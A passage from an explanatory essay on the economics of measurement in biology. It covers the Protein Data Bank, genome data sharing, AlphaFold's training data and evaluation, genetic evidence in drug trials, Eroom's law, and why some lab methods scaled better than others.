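The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures. Berman and Burley trace its history in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, but they are members of its US partner, RCSB PDB, so they are hardly neutral about its value. Deposit was voluntary at first, and by the 1980s valuable data were at risk of being lost. The structural biologist Fred Richards and colleagues drew up a petition demanding that journals publish a structure only if the researchers had deposited it. The International Union of Crystallography issued guidelines in 1989, and most journals eventually made deposit a condition of publication. The archive reached 10,000 structures in 1999 and 100,000 in 2014. By mid-2026 it had more than 250,000, according to *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive* (2026).

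The file format the archive adopted in 1976 was based on the 80-column punched card. A single file could not hold very large structures, so some ribosomes took up several. Its replacement, mmCIF, became the master format in 2014. A dictionary defines every item in an mmCIF file and its relation to the others, so software can check an entry for consistency. For example, the file links the full sequence of the protein in the sample to the amino acids that appear in the finished model. Without that link, anyone training a program on the archive would have to work out which parts of the chain are missing from each structure.

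Since 2008 crystallographers have had to deposit their X-ray measurements along with the model, so the archive can check the model against the measurements. The archive introduced a similar rule for cryo-EM maps in 2016. Specialist staff also review each entry. In 2023 RCSB PDB spent about $420 to process each new structure and about $10 a year to keep each one. Berman and Burley estimate that $420 is less than 1 percent of the cost of determining even an inexpensive structure.

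### Releasing DNA sequence every day

DNA sequences had their own archives. By the 1980s GenBank in the United States was exchanging new entries every day with its counterparts in Europe and Japan, so a sequence sent to one soon appeared in all three. But laboratories could still withhold their results. Under a 1992 policy, US government-funded groups in the Human Genome Project had six months to release their data. In February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed to release human sequence daily, long before publishing any papers about it.

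*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the practice of sharing unpublished data to biologists who studied a nematode worm. They had done this since the 1970s and 1980s to coordinate their work and check its quality. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, brought the practice to the Human Genome Project, where it also addressed fears that gene patents would hold up research. Some of the project's scientists worried that early release would spread poor data and break the usual rules of publication. Data policies in Germany, Japan and France conflicted with daily release, but those countries had to make exceptions to stay in the project because NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which supported daily release, were paying for 90 percent of the human sequencing.

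### The cost of restricting access

Celera, the project's private competitor, planned to release data every three months, according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. It stopped sequencing in 2001, when it published a draft genome. Some genes were then available only from Celera, and the public project did not finish sequencing them until 2003. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this gap to measure how restrictions affected later research. Of the 27,882 genes in her data, 1,682 had been available only from Celera for a time.

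Celera's terms were fairly mild. Academic researchers could use the data free for non-commercial work but could not redistribute them, and anyone developing a product needed a licence. Even so, by 2009 the average Celera gene had been the subject of 1.2 papers, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3 percent of Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

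That comparison is unfair to Celera, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early. Williams therefore followed the same genes over time. Celera's restrictions reduced research on a gene by about 0.11 papers a year, compared with an average of only about a quarter of a paper per gene a year. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier publications did not indicate that the first group was more promising. The two groups were soon attracting similar numbers of papers, but scientists continued to know less about the second group's links to human traits. The results were consistent with one more year of restriction causing a permanent loss of a year's research. Overall, Williams estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

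Some of this effect may have come from inconvenience, since researchers had to get the data from Celera's website or a DVD instead of the usual databases. That would still be a reason to pool data in one place. The study also doesn't show that Celera slowed genetics overall, because its competition may have made the public project finish sooner.

### How AlphaFold 2 learned from both archives

Software can translate the genes in a DNA database into protein sequences. UniProt, the main public collection of these sequences, has more than 200 million. AlphaFold 2 starts by searching such collections for relatives of the protein whose structure it is predicting, and lines up their sequences so that matching positions fall in the same column.

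Suppose that position 20 has a positive charge in half of the relatives and a negative charge in the other half, and so does position 75. If the two positions changed independently, both would be positive in a quarter of the relatives. In fact, they always have opposite charges. One likely explanation is that the two amino acids touch in the folded protein. A mutation that gave them the same charge would push them apart, so the proteins that survived were those in which both had changed. A simple measure of this pattern is

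excess = f(a, b) − f(a) × f(b)

Here f(a) is the share of relatives with amino acid a at the first position, f(b) is the share with b at the second, and f(a, b) is the share with both. For a positive charge at position 20 and a negative one at position 75, the excess is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The excess would be zero if the positions were independent.

Two positions can change together without touching. If position 20 touches 75 and 75 touches 110, for example, then 20 and 110 may also change together. Shared ancestry can also mislead, because closely related species inherit many of the same amino acids. AlphaFold 2 uses a neural network rather than a fixed formula. The network learned from known structures how patterns in sequences correspond to shapes. During training, it predicted a structure, and a program compared the prediction with the experimental answer and adjusted the network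 slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over the archive produced a network that also works on proteins whose structures nobody has solved.

The program can use the known structure of a related protein as a guide, but it does nearly as well without one, according to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). It still needed known structures for training.

John Moult's prediction competition, CASP, provided an independent test. The organisers ask for predictions of structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released, so nobody can look up the answers. The main score is

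GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström of their experimental position after software overlays the predicted structure on the experimental one. The other terms use distances of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. The assessors treated a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy. Hill and Stein report that the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

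DeepMind released the program's code in July 2021, along with 365,000 predictions. A year later its public database covered almost every known protein. The database now has about 241 million predicted structures, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*, or almost a thousand for every experimental structure in the Protein Data Bank. The predictions vary in quality. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* cites a 2022 report that about 80 percent of those then available were accurate enough to be useful.

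### What the training data cost, and who supplied them

Berman and Burley's growth figures imply that the Protein Data Bank had roughly 136,000 structures in 2017, so well over 100,000 were available to train AlphaFold 2. That year, analysts at Rutgers University estimated that replicating the archive would cost $12 billion. RCSB PDB's *Impact* estimates more than $20 billion for the current archive, assuming $100,000 per structure. The true cost would probably be lower, because many entries show the same protein with a different molecule bound, and repeating a structure is much cheaper than solving it the first time. But even a quarter of the 2017 estimate would be $3 billion, a great deal to spend on training data before anyone knew the method would work.

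Structural genomics deserves some of the credit. Its centres worldwide had solved more than 13,500 structures by 2015, about a tenth of the 2017 archive. Their contribution to AlphaFold may have been larger than that share suggests, because they looked for unfamiliar proteins, and a network probably learns more from a new kind of protein than from another version of a familiar one. Science reported in 2008 that the PSI had supplied about 40 percent of the novel structures deposited over the previous seven years, though other laboratories might have solved some of these proteins anyway. Retraining AlphaFold without the centres' structures would show how much they improved its accuracy, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

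AlphaFold achieved much of what the PSI set out to do. Cheap sequencing had made the PSI's goal steadily harder to reach, but it helped AlphaFold, because the sequence of each additional related protein gives more evidence about which positions change together.

### Experiments since AlphaFold

Prediction has not replaced measurement so far. Researchers deposited 17,063 structures in 2023, a record at the time, and more than 20,000 in 2025, according to CSA Trust's *Milestone* (2026). These totals include large batches of nearly identical structures. To measure experimental effort better, Hill and Stein excluded such batches, along with coronavirus proteins. They found that the rate of deposits up to early 2024 was the same as before AlphaFold 2's release, or slightly higher. More than 60 percent of the structures near the end of that period came from data collected after the release, so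 researchers weren't just finishing old projects.

Most researchers also did not turn to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. The program gives each prediction a confidence score out of 100, and the average score for the proteins that researchers chose to solve fell by only about one point. However, Hill and Stein cite a study by Qian that found a shift away from very well-predicted proteins within narrow classes.

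The biggest change was in how crystallographers solve the phase problem. Before AlphaFold, they used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar structure in the archive than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was under 10 points. When they used molecular replacement for a protein with no similar structure and reported the starting model, that model was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

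Structural biologists may also keep doing experiments because they have trained for years to do them, as Hill and Stein point out, but there are good scientific reasons to continue. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with X-ray maps of 102 crystal structures. Many matched closely, but about 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were a meaningful distance from their correct positions, and a drug designer who relied on one of them could waste months.

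The predictions have also affected what other biologists study. Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from a curated part of UniProt and compared those that already had an experimental structure in 2021 with those that did not. Only the second group gained much new information from AlphaFold. Before its release, research on the two groups had grown at similar rates. Afterwards, papers on the previously unsolved proteins, excluding papers that reported structures, rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the others, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024.

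Papers on the unsolved proteins were also about 50 percent more likely to cite AlphaFold, which supports Hill and Stein's explanation, though something else might have drawn attention to neglected proteins at the same time. Their comparison shows that research shifted toward these proteins, but it doesn't establish that biologists did more research in total. The unsolved proteins also started with less than a ninth as many papers each as the solved ones.

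Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research, which they measured by counting published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. This result is less certain because the estimates were noisy and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished. Drug research may not have shifted because chemists need to know what a protein does in a disease, as well as its shape, before they look for a drug that acts on it.

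### What a model needs from an archive

A field with a lot of data won't necessarily get its own AlphaFold. Such a model needs examples that pair a question with an answer. Protein Data Bank entries pair a sequence with a structure, while UniProt's sequences alone would not have been enough. The answers need a common form so that one measure of error applies to all of them. Someone also has to check them, because a model will learn a systematic mistake as readily as a fact. The examples must be varied enough to resemble the cases people will later use the model for, and a fair test requires answers that the developers haven't seen. Nobody can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough.

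The Protein Data Bank meets these conditions well for predicting the folded shape of a single protein, but much less well for other problems. It contains only structures that researchers succeeded in determining, so they can't use it to train a model to predict which proteins will fail to crystallize. Most entries also show a protein in only one shape, and AlphaFold 2 usually predicts only one, although many proteins work by moving between several.

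AI prediction is also weak for groups of proteins. Berman and Burley wrote in 2025 that no program could predict large complexes as accurately as even a lower-resolution experiment. In March 2026 the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) and its partners added predicted complexes, all pairs of identical proteins, to the AlphaFold database, according to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* illustrates their usefulness with a slime mould protein that looked disordered when AlphaFold predicted it alone, but forms a stable shape when two copies wrap around each other. Pairs of different proteins are harder to predict, partly because software must match the right partners in each species before it can look for positions that change together.

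The most important gap may be in drugs bound to proteins. AlphaFold 2 leaves out bound molecules. Newer programs such as AlphaFold 3 can include them, but the University of Oxford says AI has had a more limited effect here, largely because experimental data are scarce. Drug designers also want to know how strongly a molecule binds, and a structure shows only where it binds. Many of the relevant structures are secret. Berman and Burley estimate that drug companies hold 100,000 or more structures of proteins with small molecules bound to them, and argue that the companies could release many of the older ones without losing any commercial advantage.

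### Running instruments to produce training data

OpenBind, a consortium based at the Diamond Light Source in Britain, is trying to fill this gap by making measurements specifically for AI. It aims to produce more than 500,000 structures of proteins bound to small molecules in five years, twenty times as many as were produced in the previous 50 years, according to *Diamond will host a pioneering AI-driven drug discovery consortium*. It combines automated chemistry and fragment screening with separate measurements of how strongly each molecule binds.

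The consortium released its first data in May 2026, along with a model trained on them. Instruct-ERIC's *OpenBind's First Public Release* (2026) lists 925 observations of binding from 699 compounds, with binding strengths for 601 of them. All involve one protein from the virus EV-A71, a cause of hand, foot and mouth disease. According to Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone* (2026), the pipeline generated 800 measurements in seven months, whereas datasets of this size used to take years.

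That is about four measurements a day, and the five-year target requires about 274 structures a day. If each measurement corresponds to one structure, OpenBind has to work roughly 70 times faster. AMX already collects data from about 500 crystals a day, so the X-ray stations may not be the main obstacle. But even at FragMAX's best hit rate of 10 percent, OpenBind would need more than 2,700 crystals a day. Its hit rate should be higher with compounds chemists design from earlier hits, because these are more likely to bind.

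Covering many different proteins may be harder than producing structures quickly. Fragment screening is fast only when researchers keep using crystals of the same protein. At 1,000 structures per protein, half a million structures would cover only 500 proteins, and each new protein would need a supply of good crystals. A model trained on so few proteins might learn a lot about them but do poorly on others. OpenBind plans to add many more proteins and to hold blind tests like CASP's, which could show how well its models work on proteins they have not seen.

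## Whether cheaper measurement led to more discovery and better medicine

AlphaFold was an unplanned benefit of cheap measurement. Cheap sequencing helped biologists mostly in a more direct way, by letting them do studies they could not afford before. The gains in medicine are harder to find, especially in the number of new drugs.

### The studies that each price made possible

Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand match the main kinds of sequencing study to the cost of sequencing a human genome at the time. They round the costs to powers of ten, and the periods overlap.

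| Cost of a human genome | Period | Kind of study | How researchers saved money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million to $10 million | 2002 to 2005 | First large surveys of human variation | Sequencing selected portions |
| $10 million to $10,000 | 2002 to 2010 | Comparing species | Low coverage, small genomes |
| $1 million to $10,000 | 2008 to 2010 | A survey of a thousand or more people | Low coverage, exomes |
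| $1 million to $1,000 | 2008 to 2014 | Tumours | Chosen genes, then exomes |
| $10,000 to $1,000 | 2011 to 2019 | Inherited diseases | Exomes |

An exome is the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, plus the sequence next to it. Sequencing it has usually cost between a seventh and a third as much as sequencing the whole genome. In each period, researchers started with cheaper methods like this one before they could afford whole genomes, so there was no single price at which a kind of study suddenly became possible.

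Comparing species helped biologists find the functional parts of the human genome. Mutations in an important stretch of DNA tend to harm the animal and die out, so a stretch that has stayed nearly the same in humans, dogs and mice probably has a function. In the 2000s this was the most powerful way to find such regions. Many mammals' genomes had only twofold coverage at first, which by the coverage formula leaves about 14 percent unread, but that was enough for some comparisons. Biologists also looked for the genes behind particular traits, as in one study that searched for the genes that build a flagellum, the whip-like tail some cells swim with, by comparing species that have one with species that don't.

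The surveys of human variation found about three million differences between any two copies of the genome. They also found that people inherit neighbouring variants together in blocks, so testing one variant in a block reveals a lot about the others. Researchers could therefore study common diseases with cheap chips that test only selected positions.

Cancer researchers compared the DNA of each patient's tumour with that of healthy tissue from the same person. At the 2001 price, this would have cost about $57 billion for 300 patients. By the time the main US project finished collecting data in 2014, researchers could do it for many types of cancer, and they identified nearly 300 genes in which mutations drive the disease. Some of these genes matter in one type of cancer and others in several, and a patient's mutations can help a doctor choose a drug. Researchers can also use the share of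 reads that carry a mutation to estimate how much of a sample is cancerous. If 20 of the 100 reads at a position carry a mutation, and each cancer cell has one mutated and one normal copy, about 40 percent of the cells in the sample are cancerous. Such counts can also help researchers follow different groups of cancer cells as a tumour grows or becomes resistant to treatment.

Diseases caused by a single gene became much easier to study as the cost of a genome approached $1,000. The responsible variant usually lies in the exome, and its effect is so strong that nearly everyone with the disease has it and almost none of their healthy relatives do, so a few families can be enough to find it. The first paper to report a disease gene found this way appeared in 2010, and NHGRI then funded centres to look for the causes of as many of these diseases as possible.

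Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, both NHGRI staff, chose examples that went well. Even so, the cancer genes and disease genes are discoveries, not just data. At the 2001 price, researchers could have found only a small fraction of them.

### Sequencing as a way to count

A machine that produces billions of reads can also count molecules. When a cell uses a gene, it makes copies of the gene in RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Researchers convert the RNA into DNA, sequence a short piece of each molecule, and match the pieces to genes in the reference genome. More reads from a gene indicate that it was more active. To measure cells separately, researchers attach a different DNA tag to the RNA from each cell, just as laboratories tag samples before pooling them.

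If each cell needs 20,000 reads, one of Ultima's 10-billion-read wafers covers half a million cells. At the company's 2025 price of 24 cents per million reads, the reads for one cell cost about half a cent, not including cell preparation. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand note that the same machines made it possible to measure how DNA is packed in the nucleus and which parts are accessible.

Cheaper sequencing therefore lowered the cost of any measurement that biologists could turn into a count of DNA fragments. Measuring RNA this way shows which genes a cell is using, but the amount of RNA is only a rough guide to the amount of protein, and neither amount indicates what the protein does.

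### From a variant to a gene

Common diseases such as type 2 diabetes have been much harder to explain than single-gene diseases. In a genome-wide association study, researchers compare the genomes of people with and without a disease at a very large number of positions, looking for variants that are more common in one group. If they tested a million positions and accepted any result with less than a 1 in 20 probability of arising by chance, they would expect about 50,000 false positives. They therefore usually require a probability below 1 in 20 million, so they need very large samples to detect variants with weak effects.

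A link between a variant and a disease often doesn't identify the gene responsible. One reason is that variants are inherited in blocks, which is also what made the chips economical. If people nearly always inherit ten variants together, all ten will show nearly the same link to the disease, and researchers can't tell from the statistics which one causes it.

Most of the variants also lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins. They may change how active a gene is, but the gene can be some distance away, and the effect may occur in only one type of cell. Dozens or hundreds of variants can contribute to a disease, in different combinations in different people, so a laboratory experiment on one of them may have to detect a very small change. Sequencing whole genomes finds rare variants that the chips miss, but it doesn't solve these problems.

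Elaborate methods for finding the gene through which a variant affects disease have not done much better than choosing the gene nearest to the variant. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* (2026) compared several methods with the results of drug trials for 445 diseases. Searching for variants linked to both the disease and the activity of a particular gene was no better than choosing the nearest gene at predicting which genes would become targets of approved drugs, and neither was a score that combines several kinds of evidence. The test is narrow, because a method can identify the right gene for a disease and not be counted as correct if nobody has made a drug that acts on that gene.

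### Genetic evidence and success in drug trials

Even with these difficulties, genetic evidence seems to help predict which drugs will work. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, used a commercial database of drug programmes added since 2000. They paired each drug's target, usually a protein, with the disease the drug was meant to treat, which gave 29,476 pairs. They then looked for human genetic evidence linking the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar trait, and found it for 2,166 pairs. Finally, they compared how often the two groups succeeded:

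relative success = chance of approval with genetic evidence ÷ chance of approval without it

The ratio was 2.6 for the 13,022 pairs that had reached human trials. It was 3.7 when the evidence came from a catalogue of mainly single-gene diseases, where researchers are usually surer which gene is responsible. In most areas of medicine, the advantage was greatest in phase 2 and 3 trials, which test whether a drug works.

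The strength of a variant's effect made no significant difference. This is plausible because a common variant may change a protein's activity only slightly, while a drug blocks it almost completely. For example, genetic studies have linked cholesterol levels to the gene for the protein that statins act on.

Other studies also link genetic evidence to a drug's success. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, classified the stated reasons why 28,561 trials ended early. Trials that lacked strong genetic evidence were more likely to stop because the drug didn't work. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* found that targets were 2.84 times as likely to lead to approval when a probably harmful variant lay in the coding part of the gene. The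 figure was 1.57 when the evidence was that a variant affected both the disease and a molecular measurement such as gene activity, so knowing the right gene seems to matter a lot.

Minikel and colleagues' ratio compares the success rates of drug programmes with and without genetic support, so it can be high even when few genetic discoveries lead to drugs. For type 2 diabetes, they counted 19 genes with single-gene evidence, of which 4 were targets of drugs on the market. The 217 genes that association studies found before 2020 included only one other target, and the 645 found since then included two. A supported drug is still more likely to fail than succeed. If 10 percent of unsupported programmes succeed, a ratio of 2.6 implies that 26 percent of supported ones do.

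Genetic evidence has also had little chance to change the industry's overall success rate, because only 4.8 percent of the pairs then in trials had such support. With the same assumed success rates, that share would raise the average from 10 percent to about 10.8 percent. If half the pairs had support, the average would be 18 percent.

The calculation assumes that choosing targets for their genetic evidence would work as well as the ratio suggests, which is uncertain. Most of the evidence in the study appeared after the drug programmes had started. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* notes that earlier studies of this kind looked back at programmes that companies had mostly chosen for other reasons. Companies could not have tried harder with drugs because of genetic support that nobody yet knew about, which is an advantage of looking back, but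 it leaves open how much genetics adds when companies use it to choose new targets. The original estimate is also hard to check because the drug data are proprietary, although *ct-validation* (2026) now provides open software for repeating the analysis with public data.

### Fewer drugs per dollar

In 2012, Jack Scannell and three colleagues described a trend they called Eroom's law ("Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards). They compared how many new drugs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, approved with how much the industry spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1950 and 2010, approvals per dollar halved about every nine years, a total fall of about a hundredfold.

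The tools of drug research improved greatly in the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) repeats several examples from the 2012 paper. DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Calculating a protein structure from X-ray data took less than a thousandth of the labour it had taken 50 years earlier. The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800 times in the 1980s and 1990s, and the cost of testing collections of compounds against proteins fell tenfold after the mid-1990s.

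According to Scannell, in *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, drug approvals varied between about 20 and 30 a year until around 2010 while spending grew, so output per dollar fell. Since then, approvals have roughly doubled, and output per dollar has recovered a small part of that loss. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. Half of the 46 were for rare diseases, and Scannell notes that the number of patients eligible for each new drug has fallen.

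Drug development costs have continued to rise, but probably more slowly than before. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts the average cost per drug at the largest companies at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. US consumer prices rose by nearly half in those years. If Deloitte's figures are not adjusted for inflation, the real cost rose by about 50 percent, a pace that would double it in about 25 years. Deloitte's estimate of the yearly return companies can expect on their research spending fell from 10.1 percent in 2010 to 1.2 percent in 2022, then recovered to 7.0 percent in 2025. Much of this recovery comes from GLP-1 therapies, a new class of obesity and diabetes drugs, without which the 2025 figure would be 2.9 percent.

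### Making and testing more compounds

Combinatorial chemistry and high-throughput screening are closer to drug discovery than sequencing is, so their record is a more direct test of whether faster tools produce more drugs. In combinatorial chemistry, chemists or machines join sets of building blocks in every possible combination, so three sets of 100 blocks can give a million compounds. In high-throughput screening, robots put a tiny amount of each compound into a separate well with the target protein or living cells. A detector then picks up any change, such as a glow, that suggests the compound had an effect.

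The number of drug candidates has grown faster than the number of approvals. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number of drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025. That is a fourfold increase, while approvals roughly doubled. The count includes both new molecules and existing drugs that companies are testing for new uses. It fell to 22,940 at the start of 2026, partly because the method of collecting the data changed.

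The new tools may still have helped, since output might have been lower without them and other parts of drug development were becoming more expensive. But making and testing compounds had clearly not been the industry's main constraint. About 90 percent of drugs that enter human trials fail, and these failures account for most of the cost of development. About half fail because they don't work well enough, according to *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*. Screening can find more compounds that bind strongly to a protein, but they won't work if blocking that protein doesn't help patients.

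### Why a less accurate test can cancel a gain in speed

Scannell and Bosley studied this problem with a mathematical model. In their model, a test's predictive validity is the correlation between its results and the outcome of interest, such as benefit to patients. A correlation of 1 means that the test ranks drug candidates in exactly the order of their value in patients, and 0 means that the ranking is no better than chance.

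In the model, each candidate has a test score and a true value, both of which follow a bell curve. A company continues with candidates that score above a threshold, and a candidate is good if its true value is above another threshold. The share of correct choices is then

share of chosen candidates that are good = P(high score and high true value) ÷ P(high score)

Here P means the proportion of all candidates. Suppose that 1 percent of candidates would work in patients, and that the company wants to put the same number into trials however many it screens. If it screens ten times as many, it can be ten times as selective. The model gives these shares of good candidates among those chosen:

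| Correlation between test and patients | Keeping 1 in 1,000 | Keeping 1 in 10,000 | Keeping 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% | 15% |

With a correlation of 0.5, screening ten times as many candidates raises the share of good ones from 23 to 35 percent. But if the faster test has a correlation of 0.4, the share falls to 21 percent, slightly below the original 23. If the correlation drops to 0.3, even screening a hundred times as many candidates can't make up for it. Such a drop is plausible when a laboratory replaces a slow test in animals with a quick test on an isolated protein, although for some diseases the isolated protein can predict better.

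Scannell and Bosley think most people in drug research would regard a change of 0.1 in the correlation as small, or wouldn't know it had happened. It is much easier for a manager to count the compounds a laboratory has screened.

Several mediocre tests in a row are a poor substitute for one good test. In one example, Scannell and Bosley assumed that a tenth of candidates were good and that a tenth would pass any one test. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 with the true value required testing about 14 candidates to find each good one. Three tests, each with a correlation of 0.6 with the true value and with the other two, required about 70, because they wrongly rejected more of the good candidates. The single test also let through a smaller share of bad candidates.

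They suggest that predictive validity has declined because the best tests become unnecessary once they have been used to find good drugs. Animal tests for antibiotics and blood-pressure drugs predicted well what would work in people, so companies used them to find effective drugs. Once those drugs were cheap, there was less reason to look for more. Research moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, where the tests are worse, and researchers still use bad tests because they have nothing better. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists also tried many more compounds directly in patients. This was slow and would now be unethical, but it predicted very well what would happen in other patients.

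The explanation also fits the recovery since 2010. Genetic testing can identify small groups of patients whose disease has the same simple cause, which makes it easier to build a laboratory test that resembles the disease. Drug Target Review reports that the companies Vertex and Regeneron have concentrated on diseases with exceptionally strong genetic evidence. Sequencing may have improved drug discovery for such diseases by making the laboratory tests more accurate.

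However, nobody has directly shown that average predictive validity fell. To measure it precisely, researchers would have to test many drug candidates in patients, including candidates that had failed the earlier tests. In the model, a small decline would be enough to cancel large gains in speed, but that doesn't establish that one occurred.

### Rising standards, long delays and narrow measures

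In the same model, a higher standard for useful drugs could also explain the fall in output per dollar. Suppose tests stay as good as before, with a correlation of 0.5, and companies keep 1 candidate in 10,000. If only 1 candidate in 1,000 meets the standard, instead of 1 in 100, the share of good candidates among those chosen falls from 35 percent to about 10 percent. A company would see many more failures even though its laboratory work was no worse.

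Standards have risen. A new drug has to compete with all the older ones, which still work and are often sold as generic copies for about a tenth of the original price once their patents expire. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and more than 90 percent by the time of Scannell's essay. Scannell thinks this accumulation of good, cheap drugs is arguably the most important cause of the decline. Regulators also ask for more evidence than they did in the 1950s, so companies have to spend more on trials. An approval today is therefore not equivalent to one in 1960, although the graph of Eroom's law counts them equally.

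These causes are hard to separate from a loss of predictive validity because they are connected to it. Good, cheap drugs for one disease push companies towards other diseases that are harder to study in the laboratory. In either case, better laboratory tools may have helped, but too little to offset the growing difficulty of the task.

It is also too early to judge what cheap genomes will do for drug development. Minikel and colleagues cite averages of 13 years from a genetic discovery to the first trial of a drug based on it, and 21 years to approval. At that pace, a drug based on a discovery made in 2010, near the end of the steepest fall in sequencing costs, would be approved in 2031. Most of the gene–disease links in their study were only a few years old. The argument from delay is weaker for combinatorial chemistry and high-throughput screening, which companies had adopted by the 1990s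 and which should have affected approvals by now.

Approvals are also a crude measure of medical progress. Most new drugs are only slightly better than existing ones, while a few, such as the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, have enormous benefits. Counting approvals also leaves out the most direct medical uses of sequencing, such as diagnosing a child's inherited disease or choosing an existing drug for a cancer patient.

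Measures based on health can be more favourable. *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy* cites an estimate by the economist Frank Lichtenberg that every additional $15 billion spent on drug research saves 1.6 million years of life, or one year for about $9,400. By that measure, drug research could be an excellent investment even while the number of drugs per dollar was falling. But the estimate is an average, and it doesn't show whether a dollar spent with today's instruments saves more years of life than a dollar spent with the slower tools of 1960. Scannell finds healthy years of life an appealing measure of output, but doubts that anyone can measure them precisely enough. His reasons are that doctors take years or decades to learn how best to use a new drug, and that diagnosis, surgery and other care change at the same time.

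## The features that separate large gains from small ones

The cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 180,000-fold between 2001 and 2022. The cost of determining a protein structure fell about fourfold between 2000 and 2008, even by the figures of the programme's supporters. Both programmes had public money, large centres and production-line methods, so most of the difference probably comes from the nature of the work itself.

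Eight features of the work could explain why some gains are large and others small. Gains may be larger if the samples are uniform enough for one procedure to suit them all, and if there is one slow step to speed up instead of many in series. It may help if that step can be miniaturized, so that a machine can handle many samples in parallel. It may also help if the output is digital, with a known error rate, and if each result is easy to check. The other three features are a measurement that helps with many different questions, large and steady demand for it, and the option of sending the work to a central facility.

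| Feature | Sequencing | Crystallography of new proteins | Fragment screening | Cryo-EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform samples | Yes | No | Yes, once one protein crystallizes well | No, proteins behave differently in the ice |
| One step to speed up | Nearly, once copying moved into the machine | No, about nine in series | A few short ones | No, but no crystals needed |
| Room to run in parallel | Billions of fragments per run | Crystallization trials only | Soaking only, X-rays one crystal at a time | Hundreds of particles per image, one image at a time |
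| Digital output, known error rate | Yes, for every letter | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Cheap checking | Yes, by reading again | Partly | Yes, against crystals without fragments | Partly |
| Useful for many questions | Yes | Partly | No, mainly drug design | Yes |
| Large, steady demand | Yes | Mostly from public programmes | Growing | Growing |
| Central facilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size of the gain | Cost of a genome down 180,000-fold, 2001 to 2022 | Cost of a structure down fourfold, 2000 to 2008 | From tens of compounds at a time to 1,000 in a week | Images 11 times faster than by moving the stage; 61 times as many structures a year, 2013 to 2025 |

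The gains are measured in different units, so the ranking in the last row is only rough. Much of the rise in cryo-EM structures also came from the number of laboratories that took up the method.

### Uniform samples and steps in series

Later crystallography figures suggest that the trouble with proteins persisted as centres gained experience. *Structural genomics of infectious disease drug targets* reports the results of SSGCID, a US centre that studied proteins from disease-causing organisms. Of the 4,178 targets it had cloned, 2,376 gave soluble protein, 1,483 reached high purity, 726 formed crystals and 226 yielded an X-ray structure, about 5 percent of those cloned. The 2004 analysis of earlier pipelines implied at most 7 percent, counting from the same step. The two groups worked on different proteins, and some of SSGCID's targets were probably still in progress, but there is no sign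 of a large improvement. SSGCID's success rate ranged from 1 to 18 percent depending on the genus the protein came from.

Speeding up one step in such a series does little. At an X-ray facility in Berlin, for example, users have deposited 200 to 300 structures a year since about 2009, according to *The macromolecular crystallography beamlines of the Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin*. One of its stations got a much faster detector in early 2013, but the yearly number stayed in the same range. The staff used the extra speed to start a fragment-screening programme.

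Fragment screening shows that work on proteins can be mass-produced. It uses the same kind of molecule, the same X-ray stations and many of the same robots as the search for new structures. Outside specialised groups, researchers used to test tens of compounds at a time. *The SGC beyond structural genomics* describes how XChem, a facility at the Diamond Light Source, raised this to as many as 1,000 in less than a week. A sound-wave dispenser adds 900 compounds to crystals in half an hour, a person with a motorised stage harvests about 130 crystals an hour, and the X-ray station runs unattended for 36 hours.

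XChem could speed up fragment screening because every crystal in a screen contains the same protein. Whether samples are uniform therefore depends partly on how researchers define the task, and proteins are uniform enough when the task is to test many compounds on a single protein. Because each screen covers only one protein, fragment screening also shows that a measurement can become much faster without being useful for many questions.

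### Parallel reading

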